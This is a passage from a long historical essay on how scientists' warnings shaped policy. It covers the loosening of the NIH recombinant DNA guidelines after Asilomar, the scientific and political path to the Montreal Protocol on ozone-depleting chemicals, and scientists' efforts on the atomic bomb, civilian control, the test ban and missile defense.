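NIH did not substantially change the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978, after the threat of legislation had faded. Critics found the timing suspicious. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, said NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and had no program to measure the risks. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposed changes predated the bills then before Congress.

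NIH kept relaxing the rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that, after ten years of experience, many people believed the earlier estimates of risk had been exaggerated. Inserting genes into patients was among the main topics at the 42nd meeting of NIH's advisory committee in 1990. Grace found that the guidelines still existed in 2015 but placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

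The guidelines easily pass the ten-year test. They outlasted several changes of president, and officials kept applying them. They lasted partly because NIH could loosen them without going back to Congress, which worked well because the danger turned out to be small. Had Congress passed Kennedy's bill, the country might have kept a licensing commission for years after most experts thought it unnecessary. Had the danger been large, the same flexibility would have been a weakness, because the guidelines never bound private companies. Grace reports that companies followed them anyway, more rigorously than most universities did, because they had money for safety and strong incentives to be careful.

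It's also unclear whether the biologists could have stopped the research if it had looked much more dangerous. Everyone at Asilomar wanted to get back to work, and some thought that nobody should ever constrain science. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to believe other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe. Pollack, whose phone call had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own research had been at stake. Grace concludes that the precautions would have helped somewhat in a real emergency, but can't say whether they would have been enough. One precaution, the use of crippled E. coli, was weaker than people thought because the bacteria were better at surviving than their designers believed.

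Asilomar's safety rules had one benefit whether or not the danger was real: they forced many molecular biologists to learn better habits for handling germs. In the early 1970s many had little training in this, and some still sucked up liquid cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged tube.

### What the organizers left out

The organizers deliberately kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. One working group still recommended an international treaty against military uses. Decades later, Baltimore said that worry about engineered weapons had probably distracted people from natural germs, which he still considered more promising as weapons.

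The public was also absent. In an open letter to the conference, the group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the field wisely on their own and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public could take part. The organizers handed out copies, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the final statement, regretted that no ecologists with a global view attended.

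Berg and Baltimore think the conference succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions. They may be right, since the 150 biologists had trouble agreeing even about bacteria and probably would not have agreed about eugenics or war in four days. But this meant that people with other concerns had to raise them elsewhere, such as at Cambridge City Hall.

When biologists proposed another moratorium in 2015, this time on editing human genes that children would inherit, some of them had Asilomar in mind. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, welcomes their call for responsible research but objects to Asilomar as a model. It argues that the human genome doesn't belong to scientists, so decisions about how far to alter it must be accountable to everyone.

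## What brought governments to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer?

In 1974, chemists warned that a product other people made and sold threatened the ozone layer. Unlike the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA, they could not begin by stopping their own experiments. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible, and in 1990 to phase them out. Scientific evidence did much to bring about these agreements, but it had the most influence once action looked cheap.

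Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, forms a layer high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because they are neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades and drift high into the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

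### A prediction and a call for a ban

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in June 1974. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs. That September they publicly called for a ban on releasing the gases, which went further than many scientists thought proper. Rowland later questioned the use of making predictions if scientists only waited for them to come true.

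The possible harm was easy to understand. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007), a law professor's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, cites a 1971 estimate that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

Manufacturers disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative with no concrete evidence" to support it, which was harsh but defensible because the prediction was new. Industry groups also sponsored an American speaking tour by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who ridiculed the theory. Companies argued that each year's delay would do no harm, but this argument was weak because the gases stay in the air for decades. DuPont also promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed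 that they endangered health.

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, reviewed the theory in 1976 and largely supported it. It estimated that continued emissions would eventually reduce ozone by about 7%, but gave a range of 2% to 20% and suggested regulators could wait up to two years for better evidence. Within weeks, federal agencies announced plans to restrict aerosols anyway. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency didn't have to wait for proof. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential spray cans.

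Policymakers acted even though the warning was very uncertain. The ban's low cost helped. Sunstein notes that American consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, because skin cancer was easy to picture and giving up spray cans was little hardship.

### When the estimates fell

Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted aerosols, but most of Europe did not. European governments thought the science too speculative to justify the cost, and few of their voters were worried. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers.

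The Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984, largely because laboratories had remeasured the speed of important chemical reactions. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was already skeptical of new regulation. In 1982 members of the US delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known then what they had since learned.

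The Academy published its lower estimates of ozone loss because they were the best it had, and opponents of further controls could cite them. This is the clearest example in the ozone story of candor slowing policy down. Meanwhile, other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by 1984 world production was higher than before the aerosol bans.

American policy shifted again in 1983, after William Ruckelshaus replaced Anne Gorsuch as head of the EPA. The United States began asking other countries to join it in banning aerosol uses, which would cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans refused. In 1985 American officials emphasized a new theory that ozone might collapse suddenly once chlorine reached a certain level. European leaders called this "scare-mongering", and it seems to have persuaded hardly any of them.

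In March 1985 about 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring, but it set no limits on CFCs. Governments still disagreed about the danger, but they agreed to keep working toward a protocol with controls.

### A hole that nobody had predicted

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since measurements began in 1957. None of the leading models had predicted such a drop. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. By 1987 the thinned area, which people soon called the ozone hole, was as large as the United States.

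The ozone hole forms because winds trap very cold air over Antarctica during the polar winter. Clouds form in that air, and reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns. Scientists worked most of this out only in 1986 and 1987, after the discovery of the hole had made headlines.

In 1986, NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published a large international assessment of all the evidence on the global ozone layer. The assessment, which was not tied to any single alarming discovery, concluded that continued growth in CFC emissions would eventually cause large ozone losses.

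American industry also began to soften its opposition that year. DuPont still argued that CFCs posed no imminent hazard, but it came out in favor of an international limit. Sunstein finds the company's reasons unclear. CFCs weren't especially profitable, the publicity was bad, and American firms probably expected to do well selling substitutes, which the Europeans suspected they had already developed in secret. American firms also faced possible rules that would apply only to them. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA under the 1977 law to make it decide whether to regulate further, and a treaty would at least bind DuPont's foreign competitors.

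### The fight inside the Reagan administration

Late in 1986 the State Department approved a negotiating position that called for a freeze on CFCs followed by cuts of up to 95%. Richard Benedick, the diplomat who led the US team, took it abroad. But in early 1987 officials in the White House budget office, the Interior Department and elsewhere tried to weaken it. Some would accept a freeze but no cuts. The dispute went to the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level committee.

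Scientists including Robert Watson, who had coordinated the 1986 assessment for NASA, briefed officials on what they knew and didn't know. EPA supplied estimates of what the treaty would do:

| | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the US, in billions of 1985 dollars | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
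| Costs to the US, in billions of 1985 dollars | – | 21 | 21 |

Most of the benefits came from preventing cancer. EPA projected that without controls, over five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165 because of ozone loss. A 50% cut in CFCs would reduce that to about 200,000. The President's Council of Economic Advisers ran its own analysis and also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Benedick later called the council's study "a major break" in the argument.

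There is some reason to doubt these numbers. Five million deaths over nearly 180 years is about 28,000 a year, which sounds less dramatic. The projections also assumed that CFC use would keep growing for decades, which is largely why EPA projected a 50% loss of ozone when the Academy had recently estimated 2% to 4%. But even if EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the cost.

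Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, was the best-known opponent. In May 1987 newspapers reported that he favored "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and sunscreen, instead of a treaty. Hodel complained that the reports misrepresented him and that he only wanted the president to see the full range of options, but activists still put on hats and sunglasses for the cameras and pointed out that animals and crops couldn't do the same. In June the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50%, and the eventual elimination of the chemicals.

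That month Reagan sided with EPA and the State Department against Hodel and other longtime allies. It is harder to say what convinced him. The economists' study, the Senate vote and the briefings all came before the decision, so they pass Collier's hoop test. People often mention the skin cancer that a surgeon removed from Reagan's nose in 1985, but this is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. George Shultz, his secretary of state, recalled that Reagan wanted to take out an insurance policy against a danger that might be real. This is plausible, though Shultz often told the story decades later, when he was arguing for action on climate change.

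Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) summarizes a newspaper article by Sunstein, by then a former Obama official. He similarly credited Reagan with disregarding the ridicule of worried scientists and recognizing the value of preventing cancer. Sunstein had a stake in the story too, because he has long argued that governments should rely on cost-benefit analysis.

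### Why the negotiators set the hole aside

The negotiators agreed not to base the treaty on the ozone hole, though it seems like the best argument they had. In the summer of 1987 scientists still disagreed about its cause. Some suspected CFCs, while others proposed changes in winds or the effects of the solar cycle. The computer models that predicted global ozone loss couldn't reproduce the hole, so citing it would also have cast doubt on the models.

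If negotiators had relied on the Antarctic ozone hole and it had turned out to be natural, opponents could have dismissed the whole treaty as a mistake. The case based on global models was less dramatic, but it would hold whatever had caused the hole. NASA was flying research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile while the diplomats met in Montreal. The flights produced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole, but NASA announced the first results only at the end of September, two weeks after the signing.

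This restraint was honest and probably good tactics too. The hole may still have influenced the negotiations. Delegates read newspapers, and a minister could worry about the hole without including it in his official reasons. Sunstein quotes a study of British policy which concludes that the hole's discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It committed richer countries to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. The 50% figure was a compromise between the American proposal of 95% and the European proposal of a freeze. Developing countries, which had caused little of the damage, got ten extra years. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and required members to review the controls regularly in light of new evidence.

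### DuPont keeps its promise

In early 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its promise from the 1970s and asked it to stop making CFCs. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on March 4. He wrote that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts.

On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern midlatitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live. The northern decline since 1969 was only about 2% to 3%, but it had been measured, not just predicted. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

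The panel reported six months after the Montreal Protocol was agreed and a day after the Senate approved it, so Sunstein can't be right to list it among the assessments that helped lead to the treaty. The panel's findings are a much better explanation for the next step.

The timing is strong evidence that the panel changed DuPont's decision, because little else had changed since Heckert's letter. The old promise may have mattered too. In 1975 it let DuPont sound reasonable without having to act, because the company could say that the evidence it called for did not exist, but in 1988 critics could hold the company to it. By then the treaty had also made a market for substitutes certain, and because DuPont expected to sell them, it had much less reason to question the science.

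The chemical industry ended its campaign against the science because it could sell substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Tobacco companies had no comparable substitute for cigarettes, and their campaign went on for decades. The chemical industry had also funded serious atmospheric research alongside its publicity, which made the results harder for it to dismiss.

ICI also changed its position, which research quoted by Sunstein attributes to its growing awareness of the commercial opportunities in substitutes. Britain had been one of the most reluctant countries at Montreal, although British scientists had discovered the hole. In March 1989 the European Community agreed to a full phase-out, and Margaret Thatcher, a chemist by training, hosted an international conference in London on saving the ozone layer. In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and agreed that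 richer countries would end CFC production and use by 2000. They also created a fund to help poorer countries switch, which helped persuade China and India to join the treaty.

### Who or what deserves the credit?

Sunstein gives the simplest explanation, which is that the United States pushed for the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay. On EPA's figures, it would have gained even by acting alone. National interest also explains why Britain, with more to lose, resisted, and why the United States later rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which looked like a bad deal for it. But American officials regretted the aerosol ban in 1982, when the physics was the same. Their estimates of the danger and the cost later changed, and those estimates came from scientists, economists and engineers. National interest therefore helps explain why persuasion worked, but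 it can't replace persuasion as an explanation.

Haas gives more credit to the people who supplied the knowledge. His *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers who gathered information, spread it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his work, lists Rowland, Molina, Farman and Watson among the members, along with Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. This makes the theory hard to test, because if the officials who fought for the treaty count as members of the community, their success is also the community's.

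In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin objected to Haas's account. She argued that the science did not dictate a policy, since supporters of a freeze and supporters of near-elimination accepted much the same assessment. She thought the important people were knowledge brokers, such as EPA staff, who turned the research into arguments that policymakers could use. These brokers asked, for example, how far emissions would have to fall just to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. The answer was about 85%, and calculating it did not require a disputed model of ozone loss.

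This framing was strategic, because EPA staff preferred a question whose answer supported deep cuts. But it also directed attention to the science that researchers understood best. A broker who frames a question this way can be as candid as one who presents every model.

Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the most weight to scientific and technical assessments. For years each side had cited the scientists who supported its position. The 1986 assessment was so thorough and had so many respected contributors that opponents could no longer plausibly say the risk was imaginary. After the Montreal Protocol, separate panels assessed the technology. On these panels, engineers from companies that used CFCs worked out which uses they could replace and how soon, and often found they could move faster than expected.

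Parson thought the most important factor in the 50% cut, though, was that activist American officials took an extreme negotiating position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. Benedick's account in *Ozone Diplomacy* is similar, stressing patient negotiation and American leadership. Benedick was describing his own work, but his account is more credible because Parson, who had less to gain, reached a similar conclusion.

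Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, criticizes accounts like these for tending to treat companies as merely adapting to government decisions. Because the solution to ozone depletion was mainly technological, the few firms that could develop it had a lot of power over how fast the world phased out the chemicals.

These explanations are strongest for different years. Scientists put the problem on the agenda in 1974 and kept it there when progress stalled. American officials and the economists' figures best explain the 50% cut agreed in 1987, and assessments and substitutes best explain why governments moved from that cut to a full phase-out in under three years. If any one of these had been missing, the treaty might not have been as strong.

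### Did candor help?

The scientists' record is mostly good. The Academy gave its estimates as ranges and lowered them when the evidence changed, even though this helped its opponents. The negotiators declined to use a frightening discovery that nobody could yet explain. When the 1986 assessment and the Trends Panel reported worse news, their warnings should have been more believable because the field had recently published good news too, just as a candid expert's alarm is more credible than an advocate's. However, no document shows that a policymaker reasoned this way.

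Vivid images also helped. The words "hole" and "shield" made an invisible gas easy to think about. "Hole" is a slight exaggeration, since some ozone remains, but the loss was real and very large, so this case can't show how well a vivid image works without good evidence. The closest thing to a test is the American worst-case theory of early 1985, which was frightening but had no measurements behind it. The Europeans dismissed it. Even the hole, which had been measured, didn't persuade Britain for several years.

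EPA's estimate of five million deaths was the most deliberately shaped part of the successful case for the ban, because the agency chose a time span that produced a huge number. But other officials had access to the assumptions behind the estimate, and the skeptics among them examined those assumptions.

Some people still think the danger was overstated. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, calls the treaty a cautionary tale. Nobody can observe cancers that didn't happen, but instruments recorded the loss of ozone, and scientists traced it to chlorine.

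### Nearly forty years later

The Montreal Protocol has stayed in force through many changes of government among its 198 parties. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances is 99.5% complete. Officials still enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

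The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old chemicals last so long. The last full assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), found that their levels in the atmosphere were still falling. It projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2066 over Antarctica and 2045 over the Arctic. The projected date for the rest of the world was around 2040, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*. Scientists have issued the executive summary of the next edition, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

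The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a misleading sign of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to unusual weather and reports that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-damaging chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

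The rules also have gaps. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of production leaks, not 0.5%, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, but they agreed on a $695 million package for the fund that helps developing countries comply.

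At a 2016 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many CFCs. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 parties have ratified the amendment and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. Countries expect the amendment to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. It took effect only in 2019, so it is too recent to count as durable.

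Like the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, the Montreal Protocol lasted partly because its members could adjust it without starting again. But the ozone rules got stricter, because later evidence showed that the problem was more serious. The 50% cut that had seemed ambitious in 1987 would not have been nearly enough.

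## What changed leaders' minds about nuclear and biological weapons?

Nuclear and biological weapons belonged to governments, whereas biologists could pause their own work on recombinant DNA and governments could order companies to stop making CFCs. Governments wanted the weapons for defense and kept much of the evidence secret, so the scientists who warned about the weapons often knew the facts only because they had helped build or study them.

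Between 1945 and 1972, American scientists failed to prevent the atomic bombing of Japan and failed to put nuclear energy under international control. They had more success with civilian control of the American nuclear program, a ban on most kinds of nuclear test, a limit on missile defenses, and the American decision to give up biological weapons. In most of these successes, a leader already had some reason to want what the scientists proposed.

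### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb, was weeks from its first test. On June 1 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, decided that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory quickly wrote a reply.

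*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from American interests. It warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that an international agreement would need. It said secrecy wouldn't help for long, because other countries could overcome the American head start in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.) The report suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

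For readers who thought an international agreement was impossible, the Franck Report recommended that the United States delay revealing the bomb in order to lengthen its lead. This was honest, but it gave busy officials two conflicting proposals. The report also expressed doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, though historians still argue about how much the bombs and the Soviet attack that same week each contributed.

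Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would save. The complaint was unfair, because the report twice weighs saving American lives against the later harm.

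Compton also belonged to the Interim Committee's scientific panel, along with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. In *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) admitted that their fellow scientists disagreed, and they claimed no special competence in political or military problems. But they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use," and the committee reaffirmed its decision on June 21.

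Stimson may never have read the report itself. On June 26 an aide sent him a summary, which is included in Burr's (2005) document collection, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Kirstein (2001), in *False Dissenters*, points out that the summary misleadingly presented the scientists as opposed to any use of the bomb at that time and left out their conditions for using it.

One of Franck's coauthors, the physicist Leo Szilard, had been more successful in 1939, when he drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to atomic weapons. An economist delivered it. In 1945 Szilard got a second letter from Einstein, introducing him to Roosevelt, but the president died before they could meet. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, refused to pass Szilard's memo to the new president, Harry Truman.

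In July Szilard tried a petition, which he and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed. His cover letter for the first draft opposed, on moral grounds, using the bomb at that stage of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was narrower, stating that atomic attacks could not be justified until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them.

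General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels, then held it until August. He also had the Chicago scientists polled. Only 15% wanted the bomb used in the most effective military way, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance for surrender before the bomb was fully used. According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, somebody presented the results as 87% in favor of some military use. That figure apparently included everyone who would accept an attack after a demonstration. Truman saw neither the poll nor the petition.

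Edward Teller considered circulating the petition at Los Alamos, where scientists were building the bomb. Oppenheimer talked him out of it, saying scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller later said he was ashamed of agreeing, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

These events are weak evidence that candor fails, since the decision-makers never got the candid version. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. Still, a meeting between Franck and Stimson might not have helped. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, sent Stimson a memo asking for a warning before the attack, and it changed nothing. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb,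 which would mean the scientists were trying to change a decision he hardly knew he was making. Others think Truman made a real choice.

### Civilian control, but not international control

After Hiroshima the scientists were suddenly famous and could speak publicly. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to quickly pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a powerful new commission control of atomic research and left the military a large role. Groves testified in favor. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and at the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee did not.

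The objectors went to Washington, wrote to Congress and talked to reporters. In November they founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which peaked at about 3,000 members, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. The House committee, "flooded with scientists' protests" in the words of TIME's *The Atomic Age*, began rewriting the bill. By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support for it. Senator Brien McMahon held hearings and introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians. Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946.

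The scientists had an obvious stake in the result. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that military oversight threatened future research, which was their livelihood. They also had relevant experience, having just spent several years doing research under army rules.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* claims that the federation was instrumental in passing the McMahon Act. The protests came before Truman's retreat, so the claim passes Collier's hoop test. But the scientists weren't alone. The Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research's *Fighting for Civilian Control of Atomic Power* describes how a political group with many Hollywood members organized meetings on atomic power that featured prominent scientists. Many senators also wanted a say in a matter that the House had nearly settled after very short hearings.

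Civilian control has lasted. The commission the act created closed in the 1970s, but a civilian department still designs and builds American warheads. The scientists won less than they had hoped for, because the act also imposed harsh secrecy rules. After news broke in early 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress also gave the military a formal advisory role.

Most of these scientists wanted international control of atomic energy above all. Oppenheimer now had much better access to policymakers, and in early 1946 he helped write an official American plan for an international authority that would own uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused to accept inspections before the United States gave up its weapons, and the United States refused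 to give them up first. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

The scientists had persuaded one government to propose much of what they wanted, but that wasn't enough. Their frightening descriptions of nuclear war didn't necessarily help either. A person who fears an enemy's bomb may want disarmament or more bombs, which is what the secret American strategy paper NSC-68 called for in 1950.

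### Fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and a member of the boat's crew died that September. Many of the islanders had burns, but Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that they appeared well and happy.

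Fallout from such tests spread around the world. Parents worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It settled on grass, passed through cows into milk, and ended up in children's bones and teeth. In 1957 researchers at Columbia University, funded by Strauss's own commission, reported finding it in human bones from many countries. The next year, scientists and other residents of St. Louis began collecting baby teeth, eventually gathering about 300,000. Their first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen in children born during the 1950s.

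Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, led the best-known protest by scientists. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. He had reason to know this was risky, since the State Department had already denied him a passport over his politics. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had collected signatures, and he refused, although he could have gone to jail for contempt.

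Pauling and his opponents mostly disagreed about how to describe a small risk. Pauling stressed the total number of deaths, which would be about 30,000 worldwide if fallout killed one person in 100,000. Teller, who wanted testing to continue, compared the risk to each person with everyday dangers, such as being slightly overweight. Both men chose their framing strategically. They also had to guess at the harm, because nobody had been able to measure the effects of such low doses. Pauling assumed that half the dose would do half the harm, while Teller suggested that very low doses might do none.

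President Dwight Eisenhower heard Teller's side first. In June 1957 Teller and Lawrence told him that with a few more years of testing, they could build bombs that produced almost no fallout. That fall the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Eisenhower responded by bringing a full-time science adviser and a committee of scientists into the White House. Several of them thought a test ban was feasible. Eisenhower then shifted toward a ban, though it's hard to tell how much of this was due to his new advisers and how much to worldwide protests.

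In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of about 170 stations on land, plus some ships and inspections, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that fall and began to negotiate.

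The experts had relied on very little data about underground explosions. New American tests in October showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When American officials presented these findings in early 1959, the Soviets suspected a trick to escape an agreement. As with the falling estimates of ozone loss, being open about new evidence helped opponents of a deal.

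A lie also did damage in May 1960, when American officials said that a plane the Soviets had shot down had been studying the weather. It was a U-2 spy plane, and the Soviets had captured the pilot. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson recalls hearing from Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, that the lie ruined the president's credibility with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and ended Eisenhower's hopes of easing the Cold War.

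The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. In October 1962, the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nine months later, they and Britain agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis probably explains why Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy wanted an agreement in 1963, but not why they chose this one. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy had offered versions of it in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev had turned them all down. After the crisis, the two leaders first tried to ban all tests and failed, because Khrushchev would allow only three inspections a year and Kennedy wanted at least seven. The partial ban avoided this problem, because countries could detect tests above ground from a distance. Khrushchev's worsening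 quarrel with China may also have made him keener on a deal with the West.

The Cuban missile crisis also led to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, an obvious remedy because messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. A test ban was not an obvious response, and leaders had that option mainly because scientists and protesters had spent nine years making fallout a political problem.

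The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy promised the military an active program of underground tests. The treaty is still in force. Strontium-90 levels in milk soon fell, so most people stopped worrying about nuclear tests, even though the United States conducted more of them after 1963 than before.

### Missile defense

An antiballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming missiles. By the mid-1960s, many physicists who had studied missile defense for the government thought no such system would work against the Soviet Union, because an attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. They also thought building one would be dangerous, because each side would respond to the other's defenses by adding more missiles.

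The Johnson administration still decided to build a limited system, Sentinel, with sites near several big cities. People who lived near the sites were the first to cause it serious trouble. In *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, the record of a January 1969 hearing, one speaker describes protests in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles and complains that he had expected the sites to be far from population centers. In March, President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos in thinly populated areas. Residents near the city sites no longer had their reason to object, but most of the physicists' objections still applied.

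In 1969 Kistiakowsky and other former government science advisers took the new step of publicly opposing a president's plan, Nixon's Safeguard missile defense system. In The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, Kistiakowsky recalls having qualms about testifying publicly even for the test ban in 1963, when the administration had asked him to. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations held six days of hearings on missile defense in March 1969 (*Strategic and foreign policy implications of ABM systems*, 1969). In June Herbert York, once the Pentagon's head of research, told a House subcommittee that he shared Nixon's aim of protecting the American deterrent but didn't think Safeguard would do it effectively (Federation of American Scientists, 1969).

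John Foster, who held York's old job at the Pentagon by 1969, defended Safeguard by citing a confidential report from a panel of scientists. Sidney Drell, a member of the panel, protested that it had never made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. *Advice and Dissent*, by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, quotes Drell's protest and argues that officials repeatedly misrepresented such advice. Officials had also misdescribed the Franck Report, but the scientists who wrote it were working in secret and couldn't correct them.

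In papers from early 1970, some White House officials privately worried about what would happen when the doubts of the government's own scientific advisers leaked.

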